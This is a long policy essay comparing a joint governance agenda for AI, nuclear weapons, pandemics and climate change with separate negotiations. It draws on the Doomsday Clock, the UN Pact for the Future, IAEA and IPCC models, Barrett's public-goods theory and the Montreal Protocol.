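The best-known joint assessment is the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bomb, created it in 1947 to show how close humanity was to nuclear catastrophe, with midnight representing the catastrophe. On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin's experts set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

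The artist Martyl Langsdorf originally set the clock at seven minutes to midnight partly because it "looked good" to her, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. The Bulletin's editor decided when to move the hands until his death in 1973, and a board of experts, now numbering 18, has done so since. The board meets twice a year, consults colleagues and a group of sponsors that includes Nobel laureates, and announces the time each January. It has considered climate change since 2007 and now also considers "disruptive technologies", including AI and biotechnology.

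The experts who set the Doomsday Clock have to agree on whether things are getting better or worse overall, which means setting aside "all nuance", as an interviewee put it in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that they do not calculate the time from data. She has also acknowledged that midnight is harder to define for climate change than for nuclear war, because climate damage may take years to appear.

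Critics think this makes the Clock nearly meaningless. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, asks where its formal methodology is and whether anyone has reviewed it. Since the Clock has never been further than 17 minutes from midnight, he compares it to a scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. Oddly, the Clock also stood at seven minutes during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, further from midnight than in 2007. Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* argues that the Clock may add to the instability it is meant to reduce.

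Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts that there is little data on events that are extremely rare or have never happened, but thinks the Doomsday Clock is valuable because its settings come from sound scientific and political analysis. That is a fair defence of the experts' written statements, which anyone can read and dispute, but a weaker defence of the time they choose. They moved the Clock four seconds closer to midnight between 2025 and 2026, and there is no way to tell how much of that change was due to AI, or to AI's effect on nuclear weapons.

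In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018), Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett proposed a more systematic approach: studying all such risks together to find the best opportunities to reduce the total. This is useful when a measure reduces one danger but increases another. Nuclear power, for instance, can replace coal, but the technology for enriching its fuel can also produce material for bombs. A climate specialist might recommend it and an arms control specialist might object, though both could be right within their own fields.

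Researchers who study "polycrisis" are more interested in how crises spread. In *Global polycrisis* (2024), Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues define the term as crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and significantly damage humanity's prospects. They describe three ways crises can become entangled. Several systems may share an underlying stress, a crisis in one system may set off a crisis in another, or two crises may keep making each other worse.

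Great-power rivalry is an example of the first, since it strains nearly every negotiation. A faulty AI warning that led to a nuclear alert would be an example of the second. The third could occur if rivalry prevented arms control and the resulting build-up of weapons increased the rivalry. These distinctions are helpful, but governments can't use them to judge how strong any particular link is. Almost everything in world politics is connected to everything else in some way, so a diagram of the connections can justify an agenda of nearly any size.

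### One agenda, or bridges between specialists?

Most of the links described above connect only two dangers. Four dangers can form six pairs, and four of those pairs have a fairly clear mechanism: AI with nuclear weapons, AI with biological threats, AI with the climate, and climate with disease. In the fifth pair, nuclear war and the climate, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. This would make a nuclear war far worse but does not make one more likely. There is little evidence of a direct link between nuclear weapons and pandemics.

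When only two dangers are involved, it makes sense to bring together the specialists in those two. Ecologists who track bats need to talk to health agencies. Officers who run missile warning systems need to talk to AI engineers, but a virologist would have little to contribute to that discussion.

Perry World House is working on one such link, between AI and nuclear diplomacy. Its researchers think that nuclear powers may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other AI or nuclear questions, and that nuclear diplomacy could benefit from the current interest in managing AI. They also think an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years, even though AI is changing fast, because armed forces are slow to adopt new technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes two proposals from other experts that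 do not depend on progress on climate finance or vaccines: a ban on AI in certain nuclear systems and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

Guterres's speech also offers another reason to link institutions deliberately. He urged countries to use the new AI dialogue and scientific panel to build cooperation, but neither may deal with military AI, so his warning about nuclear command falls outside their work. If nobody takes responsibility for a problem that lies between two institutions, each can reasonably assume that it is the other's responsibility.

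Supporters of a joint agenda can reply that some causes affect all the dangers at once, so links between pairs of agencies will not deal with them. One is rivalry between great powers, and another is false information, which AI makes easier to produce. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expects false information to hinder action on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. People who cannot agree on whether an outbreak is real will struggle to agree on a response, however well the health and climate agencies work together.

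This is a good reply, but it does not support the particular agenda The Elders put forward in 2024. None of their four requests is about ending wars, improving relations between great powers in general, or protecting public information. The Elders had a separate programme on conflict, but an agenda based on interactions would probably put conflict first.

The reply is a stronger argument for studying the dangers together than for negotiating on them together. Someone has to notice when a measure against one danger increases another, or when neither of two institutions is handling a problem, and specialists in a single field are badly placed to do so. A small team of analysts could do this while governments kept their negotiations on each danger separate.

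## The case for common institutions

António Guterres wants governments to study and prepare for global dangers together. In the United Nations report *Our Common Agenda* (2021), which UN members had requested the year before, he argued that nuclear weapons, climate change, new technologies and diseases that jump from animals to people had created catastrophic risks on "multiple, interrelated fronts". He wanted the UN to publish a study of global risks every five years and have an Emergency Platform ready for any worldwide crisis. Governments could agree on these and other reforms at a Summit of the Future.

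His plan for the summit still kept the subjects fairly separate. He suggested seven tracks, including one each for climate and sustainable development, peace and security, digital technology, and major risks. He mentioned AI in only one sentence of his proposal for the digital track, writing that a Global Digital Compact could promote regulation to keep AI in line with "shared global values". The summit would give all these subjects a common deadline, but governments could still negotiate on each one separately.

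### An Emergency Platform for any crisis

Guterres thought preparations should be "agnostic as to the type of crisis", because nobody knows which disaster will come next. His examples included another pandemic, a biological attack, a nuclear event and a technology beyond effective regulation. The Emergency Platform would be a set of procedures rather than a permanent organisation. A large enough crisis would trigger it automatically, bringing together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and outside experts.

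He gave the details two years later in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform. Before doing so, he would consult the Assembly's president, the relevant governments and agencies and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. He would consider how severe the crisis was, how many people, countries and sectors it affected, and whether an existing body could deal with it. Participants would promise money, expertise or policy changes and have to account for whether they delivered. The platform would close after a fixed period unless he extended it.

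Common institutions could be useful in a pandemic. WHO can coordinate the medical response, but a pandemic also disrupts trade, schooling and government finances, which other organisations handle. Guterres wrote that the pandemic treaty, then under negotiation, would need something alongside it to address these secondary effects.

Guterres counted two such shocks so far this century: COVID-19 and the rise in the cost of living in 2022. During the second, he set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance, with six heads of state and government as its champions. The General Assembly welcomed it a month later. So he could already bring people together without new authority. The platform would have made this quicker and more predictable. He also wanted agencies and international lenders to report to him on their part in the response.

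The platform suits some of the four dangers better than others. It is for responding to disasters, whereas The Elders' requests on clean energy, nuclear weapons and AI are mainly about preventing them. When Guterres listed possible shocks in 2023, he included pandemics, climate disasters and cyberattacks but did not name nuclear war or AI. Either could fall under his last category, "unforeseen risks", but a meeting of agencies and lenders could do very little about a nuclear war that had begun.

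UN members liked the idea at first, though they asked who would pay for the platform, what would trigger it and whether it would duplicate existing work. An early draft of the summit agreement included it, according to the German Council for Sustainable Development's *A pact for the future*. Guterres had asked for standing authority to act in a crisis, but in the final version governments asked only that the UN "consider approaches" to strengthening its response "within existing authorities". The United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, a page that tracks this commitment, lists a task team and a short paper as complete by mid-2025, with consultations to follow later that year.

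### What governments removed from the pact

Governments adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September 2024, with the Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations as annexes. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) describes "a series of broken silence procedures" beforehand, in which governments objected to texts that the chair had circulated and would otherwise have treated as agreed once a deadline passed.

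The first draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 26 January, was bolder on climate than the final version. In it, governments recognised the need to accelerate "the transition away from fossil fuels" and promised to set a deadline for ending fossil fuel subsidies. All mention of fossil fuels had disappeared by mid-July, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. Common Dreams reported that 77 public figures signed a letter in protest.

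*The Pact for the Future* (2024), the final text from the United Nations, restored the transition away from fossil fuels in much the same words that governments had accepted at COP28 in Dubai nine months earlier, but it did not restore the deadline. Governments committed to phasing out "inefficient" subsidies "as soon as possible", and each would decide its own contribution. The head of Greenpeace International told Euronews (2024) that repeating the Dubai agreement was a good first step but the "bare minimum". It is hard to see what the climate talks gained from a summit that mostly repeated their conclusions.

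The language on nuclear weapons changed more subtly. The January draft called the weapons themselves "an existential threat to humanity", while the final text says only that nuclear war "could" be one. A nuclear-armed government can accept this much more easily, since it can argue that its weapons prevent such a war. Governments kept the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons but dropped the draft's request that nuclear states rely on them less in their security strategies. Even so, Guterres called the pact the first agreed multilateral support for nuclear disarmament in more than a decade, Africanews reported. The general summit reached an agreed statement after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's specialised conferences in 2015 and 2022 had failed to agree on a final document.

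Governments retreated on military AI between the January draft and the agreement they had reached by September. The draft called on them to conclude "without delay" a binding treaty against autonomous weapons that operate without human control. They settled for further work by an expert group on an instrument and "other possible measures", according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. They also agreed to keep assessing the risks of military AI instead of committing to develop rules for it, as the draft had proposed.

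Governments were more ambitious about civilian AI. The single sentence of 2021 grew into 14 articles of the Global Digital Compact, which provided for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres called the compact the first "truly universal agreement" on governing AI. AI, the issue with the fewest institutions of its own, apparently gained the most from the summit, probably because few governments had an existing arrangement to defend.

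Health gained less from the pact. The January draft had promised preparation for natural, accidental and deliberate biological risks, and a follow-up to a 2023 UN meeting on pandemics. The final text includes universal health coverage among its measures against poverty. But the pandemic treaty remained with the WHO throughout, and governments had reduced the Emergency Platform, the summit's main new idea for health emergencies, to a consultation. Guterres said that the pact included measures for "an immediate and coordinated response" to complex shocks such as pandemics, but it only promises to consider approaches to such a response.

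The most revealing change was the removal of a link between climate and security. In the January draft, governments were to urge the Security Council to consider climate change when setting the mandates of peace operations. Devex's *Link between climate and peace cut from UN Pact for the Future* reports that this language was cut after objections from Russia and other large emerging economies. These governments accepted a document with one chapter that covered climate and another on security, but not a sentence giving the Security Council a role in climate.

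The Declaration on Future Generations was supposed to lead to the appointment of a special envoy, a post The Elders also support. In March 2025 Guterres said he would appoint one later that year, according to UN Geneva (2025). In September The Elders still referred to an envoy "once appointed". Heads of government are due to review the whole pact, which is not legally binding, in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

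### Copying the climate panel

Governments can also borrow an institution's design from one issue and use it for another. This is a weaker link, since the two bodies never have to meet, but it has had more success with AI than attempts to build shared institutions.

The AI panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988 to assess climate science. Both panels review existing research instead of doing their own, and avoid prescribing policy. In 2021, Guterres praised the IPCC as a body that could keep international cooperation "evidence driven". In November 2026, he told the Security Council that the AI panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", as Xinhua reported.

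The IPCC and the AI panel differ in how they involve governments. Governments belong to the IPCC, and their delegates approve the summary of each major report line by line. This is slow, and it lets a government with something to lose argue over the wording. But once a government has approved a sentence, its negotiators can't easily dispute the science at the next COP. The AI panel's experts don't need governments to approve their findings, so they can report every year, while the IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full set of assessments. But governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved. Even approval protects findings only partly, as the political attacks on the IPCC in 2026 show.

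The AI panel also has less access to evidence than the climate panel. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, and many of their records are public, but much of the evidence about the most capable AI systems belongs to the companies that build them. A panel that summarises existing research will miss whatever those companies choose not to publish.

The largest difference is in what governments can do after the scientists report. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the climate convention two years later. The convention's members can adopt decisions and negotiate treaties at their COPs. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, pointed out at the UN in September 2024 that AI had no equivalent, according to Just Security. The AI dialogue has since provided an annual meeting, but it did not come with a convention and cannot make rules.

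Excluding military AI also leaves out the use of AI in nuclear command, the danger that worried The Elders that week. Their chair, Juan Manuel Santos, cited it and told the summit that institutions governing AI should be transparent and inclusive.

### Copying the nuclear inspectors

Other proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Guterres said the following month that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only governments could create one. In its 2024 report, his advisory body on AI proposed a small AI office within the UN Secretariat rather than an agency.

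Since 1957 the IAEA has helped countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checked that they are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, compare them with a country's records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. If a country breaks the rules, the agency can report it to the Security Council.

An AI agency could offer the same basic exchange. Countries that opened their data centres to inspectors might get help with computing power or useful applications. The agency could also set common safety standards, as the IAEA does for nuclear plants. Guterres moved closer to this model in his November 2026 speech by calling for common baselines for the most advanced systems, shared methods for verifying risks, and independent oversight. He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust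 because governments hold the makers to account.

Nuclear inspections would be difficult to reproduce for AI. Uranium and plutonium are physical materials that only a limited number of facilities can produce, so inspectors know roughly what to count. They could count advanced chips too, but they could not tell from the number of chips in a building what its owner is training or how safe the result will be. A finished model is also a file that people can copy.

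The IAEA's legal position would be even harder to reproduce. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but the five nuclear states it recognises decide which of their facilities to open. The companies building the most capable AI are mainly in two of those states, the United States and China. Under the same rules, an AI agency could inspect the facilities that matter most only if those two governments chose to open them. To require inspections, it would need both governments to accept obligations that they have never accepted for their nuclear weapons programmes.

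### Adding the dangers to the UN Charter

A more ambitious idea is to amend the UN Charter to address these dangers. In their 2025 paper, The Elders note that the Charter says nothing about climate change, AI or nuclear weapons, and expect these omissions to become "more glaring over time". They see growing momentum for reform, with support from Brazil, South Africa and India. But they don't suggest any wording, and Charter reform isn't among their nine proposals for action, appearing only at the end as one of several other ideas worth considering.

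The Charter does not mention nuclear weapons because governments signed it in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. The omission did not stop the General Assembly from creating a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution, in January 1946. The commission failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections and disarmament, and a mention in the Charter would hardly have settled that dispute.

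Amending the Charter is also extremely difficult. Two-thirds of UN members must ratify an amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any of the five can block it. The Elders draw some hope from the expansion of the Council from 11 to 15 seats in 1965. Only one permanent member supported the change in the General Assembly vote, yet all five ratified it within two years. But that amendment did not affect their vetoes. Governments that refused to mention climate change in connection with the Security Council in a non-binding pact seem unlikely to do so in a binding treaty.

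### One institution or many?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to examine whether AI should have one main institution or several. Their arguments therefore apply only by analogy to a body that would cover AI and climate change together.

Their argument for centralisation is that one institution has more authority than several small ones and can settle conflicts between them. One of their examples is the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the ozone and climate treaties worked against each other, and no central authority could resolve the conflict.

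A single institution can also be cheaper and easier to take part in. A rich country can send specialists to a dozen meetings, but a small one may have only a few diplomats to cover them all. If governments discuss a subject in many forums, poor countries may have a formal right to attend but no real influence.

Large institutions, however, are slow. The three researchers compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The second round also covered many more subjects, such as services and patents, so the number of countries was not the only cause of delay. But a joint institution for four dangers would also have many members and subjects.

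Central institutions can also be brittle. If governments design one badly, or technology changes faster than its rules, there may be no alternative body to take over. A company or government that wants to weaken the rules needs to capture only one institution. And to get broad membership, governments often have to accept weaker rules.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body could work for a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The four dangers do not look like such a set, because AI safety standards, warhead limits, vaccine supplies and clean-energy finance require different experts, different ways of checking compliance and largely different participants.

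The ozone example is also a good argument for better coordination but a weak one for a single institution. Governments eventually solved the problem in 2016 by amending the ozone treaty to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, without merging it with the climate convention. They needed people in one institution to notice what the other was doing and act on it, which took far too long.

### Vetoes, money and the open door

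The main objection to a common institution is that a government could obstruct work on all four issues by blocking one negotiation instead of four. Russia came close to testing this at the summit when it proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty, with support from Iran, North Korea and a few others. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Russia's representative complained that governments had broken a promise to agree on the pact by consensus in advance.

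Russia's attempt to amend the pact failed. The Congo led the opposition on behalf of the African countries, and the General Assembly declined to act on the amendment by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the pact by consensus, as the UN Sustainable Development Group's *Pact for the Future* explains. So a universal body can overrule a small minority when most members want a result. But Russia was easier to overrule because the pact was not binding. Russia had also already helped to remove the link between climate and security during the drafting.

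In the Security Council, Russia could have blocked agreement with its vote alone. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called at the summit for an end to the veto, according to the United Nations' *Warning Inaction Could Create ‘Dark Future’, Delegates Urge Remaking Global Governance*. Ending the veto would require amending the Charter, which the countries with vetoes can prevent.

Funding raises a similar problem. The Elders point out that mandatory dues provide less than 20% of WHO's base budget, so most of the rest depends on what donors choose to give. Suppose four bodies of equal size each get 20% of their budget from the same country, and it stops funding one of them because it objects to that body's work. That body loses 20% of its budget, and the other three lose nothing. If the four had merged, the country's withdrawal could cut funding for all of their work by 20%.

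Merging separate bodies into a common institution might make a donor country less likely to leave. A government that disliked the climate programme might keep paying because it valued disease monitoring. This is probably the best financial argument for a common institution, though it depends on how strongly the donor feels about each issue. Separate budgets offer limited protection when a government decides to leave many bodies at once, as the United States has done.

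The Elders say that when some governments obstruct agreement, willing ones should go ahead and let the others join later. Guterres allowed for this in 2021, when he wrote that small "mini-lateral" groups could grow over time to include more members. Some taxes work well this way because each participating country raises useful money whether or not the rest join. The Elders note that several countries have long taxed flights to pay for HIV testing and vaccines, and they think a coordinated tax on billionaires could work without every country taking part.

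Coalitions are much less useful when the country causing the danger is not a member. Fifty governments could agree on excellent rules for frontier AI, but if the United States and China stayed out, the rules would not cover most of the companies building it. Likewise, no coalition can reduce the American and Russian nuclear arsenals unless those two countries take part. Keeping membership open helps only if the missing countries have a reason to join.

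This answer also weakens the case for a common institution, because the governments willing to act differ from issue to issue. Small island states want a rapid end to fossil fuels but have no warheads to give up. A government might join a vaccine fund but refuse to let inspectors into its data centres. If a different group goes ahead on each danger, each group will need its own rules and budget, and the common institution will have little to do beyond sharing information between them.

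## The case for separate negotiations

Different governments could act on each danger, partly because the dangers work differently. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), discusses climate change, nuclear proliferation and pandemics together, as problems of supplying global public goods. But he does not think governments can solve them all in the same way, and in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he argued that there are "no off-the-shelf cures" because the problems differ too much.

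Supporters of separate negotiations can accept that short-term politics worsens all four dangers and still make a strong case. For each danger, negotiators need to know which countries' efforts count most and what would persuade those countries to make them.

### Whose effort counts

Barrett sorts public goods by how countries' separate efforts combine. Suppose four countries put 1, 3, 6 and 10 units of effort into protecting the world from a threat. If their efforts add up, the world gets 20 units of protection. If protection depends on the weakest participant, it gets 1. If it depends on the single best effort, it gets 10.

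Now suppose a donor can pay for 2 more units. If protection is the sum of all four countries' efforts, spending the money in any of them raises it to 22. If protection depends on the weakest effort, the donor must help the first country, which raises protection from 1 to 3. If it depends on the strongest effort, the donor should give everything to the fourth country, which is already doing the most. A donor that always helped the same country would waste its money in at least one of these cases.

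The climate responds to the world's total greenhouse gas emissions. Reviewing Barrett's book, Jonathan Anomaly (2009) points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter, so an agreement could succeed without them. It would have to include the largest emitters, but they worry that if they make fossil fuels expensive, factories will move to countries that have not, and emissions there will rise.

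Controlling outbreaks depends much more on the weakest participant. When SARS appeared in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. Barrett notes that China had no legal duty to report it, since international health rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A rich country can buy excellent laboratories and still learn too late about an outbreak abroad. Helping weaker countries is often the best way to improve their outbreak control.

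Vaccine research is a best-effort problem, since one good vaccine can serve everyone. Scientists in the United States developed two polio vaccines mainly for Americans, and the rest of the world later used them. Rich countries benefit enough from research on their own diseases to pay for it, but research on tropical diseases has to wait until donors fund it or the affected countries pool their money.

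Barrett also writes about mutual restraint, which he describes as "agreeing what states ought not to do". This is difficult because each country would like the others to hold back while it stays free to act. Nuclear arms control fits this description best, and it helps that two countries own most of the weapons.

Barrett explains the advantage of having few countries in an agreement with the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. If Canada cheats, the United States can threaten to start polluting again, and Canada will believe it because Americans have little reason to keep paying for a clean-up alone. If a hundred countries shared the lakes, the threat would be much less believable, because any country that resumed polluting to punish one cheat would spoil the water for itself and for everyone who had kept the agreement.

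Arms control has roughly followed this logic. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) describes how governments first agreed on test bans and kept nuclear weapons out of places such as Antarctica and the seabed. Washington and Moscow then negotiated bilateral treaties, from SALT I in the 1970s to New START.

These categories overlap. Barrett describes protecting the ozone layer as both a sum of efforts and a case of mutual restraint. The WHO Pandemic Agreement covers both disease surveillance, a weakest-link problem, and vaccines, a best-effort problem. So a difference in kind does not prove that governments must negotiate separately. But governments negotiating on all four dangers together would have to solve several kinds of problem at once, each with a different set of essential countries.

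### Where does AI belong?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies three of these categories to AI. Common safety standards need effort from many countries, because developers might otherwise move to wherever the rules are least strict. Basic monitoring has to reach every place where companies build or use AI, because one unsafe system could endanger everyone. A breakthrough in making systems reliable might need only one good laboratory.

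AI's place among these problems depends partly on whether a single careless developer could harm the whole world. If one could, AI resembles disease control. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes a version of this argument, claiming that even well-governed states remain vulnerable because AI relies on data, infrastructure and supply chains that cross borders. If most of the harm instead builds up gradually from many systems, AI is more like climate change, and each country's rules do some good whether or not other countries adopt similar ones.

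The number of organisations that can build frontier AI also matters. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick write that only a handful of countries develop the most advanced systems and chips, but that AI models are hard to keep within borders. While there are few developers, their governments could try the kind of mutual restraint that Washington and Moscow practised. If hundreds of groups could build dangerous systems, a deal between two governments would no longer be enough, and nearly every country would have to enforce the rules.

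People who disagree about these facts will also disagree about which precedent to follow. The facts may change within a few years, which is a good reason to keep the AI talks separate. Negotiators could then change the membership and rules of an AI agreement without reopening agreements on emissions or warheads.

Even a breakthrough in AI safety might not spread as the polio vaccines did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that developers can share some safety advances because these give them little competitive advantage, and points out that Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that other safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, better tools for seeing how a model works can help people supervise it, but can also help them build riskier applications. A government may not want its rival to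 have those tools.

### The four dangers compared

The table sets out the main differences a negotiator would face. Its entries on AI are the least certain.

| | Emissions | Outbreaks | Nuclear arms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must agree** | The largest emitters | Nearly every country | The United States and Russia first, and increasingly China | The United States and China at least; many more if the ability to build frontier AI spreads |
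| **What to verify, and how** | Emissions, using energy records, national reports and satellites | Prompt reporting, using laboratories and disease surveillance | Warheads and missiles, using inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Large training runs and the safety of models, perhaps using chip counts and tests; no agreed method |
| **Who pays** | Energy users and investors, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Each country's health system, with donors helping the weakest | Each government, for its own forces and inspectors | Mostly developers; no settled way of helping poorer countries |
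| **How fast the problem changes** | Over decades | Within days or weeks | Over years, but within minutes in a crisis | Within months |
| **Role of private firms** | Sell fossil fuels and their replacements | Develop and make vaccines and tests | Build weapons for governments | Build AI systems and decide when to release them |

A country can be essential to one of these negotiations and almost irrelevant to another. A small, poor state with a weak health service may be where the next pandemic begins, but it has hardly any emissions to cut and no nuclear weapons. In a joint negotiation it would have a say on all four subjects but something important to offer on only one.

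Verification needs specialists, because inspectors cannot always check the obvious measure. Barrett gives the example of oil tankers, which used to carry ballast water in their oil tanks and flush the dirty water into the sea. For decades governments tried to limit how much oil a ship could release, but they had no good way to detect violations. In the 1970s they began to require separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could check for these by looking at the ship, and compliance became almost universal. Negotiators on AI have yet to find a requirement that is as easy to check. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) observes that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so they will need foreign help with any check that tracks chips.

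The costs also fall differently. Cutting emissions takes enormous investment, some of it in countries that cannot afford it, so climate talks are largely about money. Two nuclear powers that agree to build fewer weapons may save money, and their negotiators worry much more about cheating than about cost.

The faster a technology changes, the sooner an agreement about it becomes outdated. New START kept the same warhead limit from 2010 until 2026, and the limit still made sense when the treaty expired. If governments had agreed on a technical limit for AI in 2010, it would have been useless long before 2026. AI rules need frequent revision, whereas a warhead limit is more reassuring if it stays fixed.

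Private control may be the biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons. A president who signs an arms treaty controls the weapons it covers. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments have considerable power over those companies, but they would have to use it domestically before they could keep an international commitment.

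### How governments protected the ozone layer

The leading example of a successful single-issue negotiation is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in aerosol cans and refrigerators, were destroying this layer, which filters out ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts.

In the late 1970s, before there was a treaty, the United States, Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned CFCs in aerosols. Barrett cites a 1988 American government estimate that helps explain why. Making the treaty's cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. Americans would gain nearly $3.6 trillion if other countries made the cuts too, and about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost, even if the United States acted alone.

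Other countries still had a reason to leave the cuts in CFCs to the Americans, and factories making CFCs could move abroad. The 1987 treaty required members to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1999. Negotiators added two provisions to bring in more countries. The treaty would take effect only once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Members would then restrict trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them, and possibly also in products made using them.

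A hypothetical example shows how these provisions worked together. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying outside the treaty but loses 1 in trade for every country that has joined. It is better off outside when there are 5 members, but it should join when there are 15. The entry threshold meant the treaty would start with enough large economies to make staying out expensive. Members also had a selfish reason to impose the threatened trade restrictions, because these kept the CFC industry from moving to countries outside the treaty.

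The same method has worked less well for an agreement on Atlantic tuna. Members restricted imports from countries that undermined the agreement, but it had only about 35 members when Barrett wrote, so those countries could sell their fish elsewhere.

Poorer countries had less to gain from saving the ozone layer, because ozone loss was greatest near the poles and people with white skin faced the greatest risk. They also had more urgent priorities. In 1990 the members agreed that industrial countries would pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Their fund had raised $1.6 billion by 2006, and non-payment was not a serious problem. By then, governments were eliminating almost 100 ozone-damaging chemicals.

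Both exchanges stayed within one issue. Members restricted trade in the chemicals that caused the damage, and the fund paid to replace those chemicals. Members did not have to settle disputes about missiles or medicines first, although the trade restrictions could be considered a mild form of issue linkage.

Barrett uses the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, to answer people who blame inaction on a lack of political will, as The Elders do. In an interview with Columbia University's school of international affairs, he said people should ask why governments had the political will to act on ozone but not on climate change. He mainly compares the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty adopted in 1997. Anomaly explains that Kyoto set limits for only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others without any. It also had no trade restrictions like Montreal's. Other countries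 went ahead when the United States declined to ratify it, so the United States lost little by staying out.

The two treaties were only ten years apart, so leadership alone can hardly explain the difference between them. Their design doesn't fully explain it either, because ozone was also an easier problem. CFCs had fairly cheap substitutes, while clean energy was then much more expensive than fossil fuels. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that people could easily understand the threat of skin cancer, scientists agreed about the cause, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. AI has few of these advantages, and Chesterman calls it "a fast-moving challenge with no consensus".

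Governments could not simply copy the trade restrictions, either. *Earth stewardship* describes a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for a climate club, whose members would give one another trade benefits denied to outsiders. Such a club would affect far more of the economy than the ozone rules did, since almost every product takes energy to make. Trade penalties could do harm in an outbreak, because a country that expects to lose trade after reporting a new disease has a reason to hide it. Trade penalties may suit AI better, if the countries that make advanced chips are willing to withhold them from governments that reject common rules.

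In *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024) attribute the protocol's success to fairness, flexibility and accountability, and want governments to apply the same principles to drug-resistant infections. These principles also make sense for AI and climate change, but governments can copy ideas from another treaty without negotiating the two together.

### Many small bodies instead of one

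Even climate change may be too varied for a single institution. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) found that governments had created a "regime complex" to address it rather than one integrated system. A regime complex is a loosely connected set of specialised agreements and organisations with nobody in charge of the whole.

Keohane and Victor expect governments to build a comprehensive system only when nearly all the most powerful countries want similar things across the whole subject. These countries want different things on climate change, so governments make progress on whichever parts they can. The World Bank started organising a large fund to reduce deforestation while UN talks on deforestation were stuck. Some studies found that the Montreal Protocol had done more than the Kyoto Protocol to limit greenhouse gases, because many of the chemicals that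 damage the ozone layer also warm the planet.

A regime complex is therefore less likely to fail all at once. It also lets governments experiment, which helps when they are unsure what a policy will cost or whether it will work. If governments cannot agree on one system for climate change, they will surely find it harder to agree on one that also covers AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

Keohane and Victor describe a mixed record for broad summits. When the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, met in Pittsburgh in 2009, energy was one of 17 issues on the agenda, and the financial crisis seemed more urgent. The leaders made little progress on emissions in general, but they did agree to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. Keohane and Victor think it helped that the G20 involves finance and industry officials much more than other groups do.

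Many parts of a regime complex are minilateral clubs. In theory, a few countries can agree more quickly than all the parties to a universal treaty, and they can keep some benefits, such as new technology or easier trade, for members only. This reduces free-riding, since a country has to join and contribute to get those benefits.

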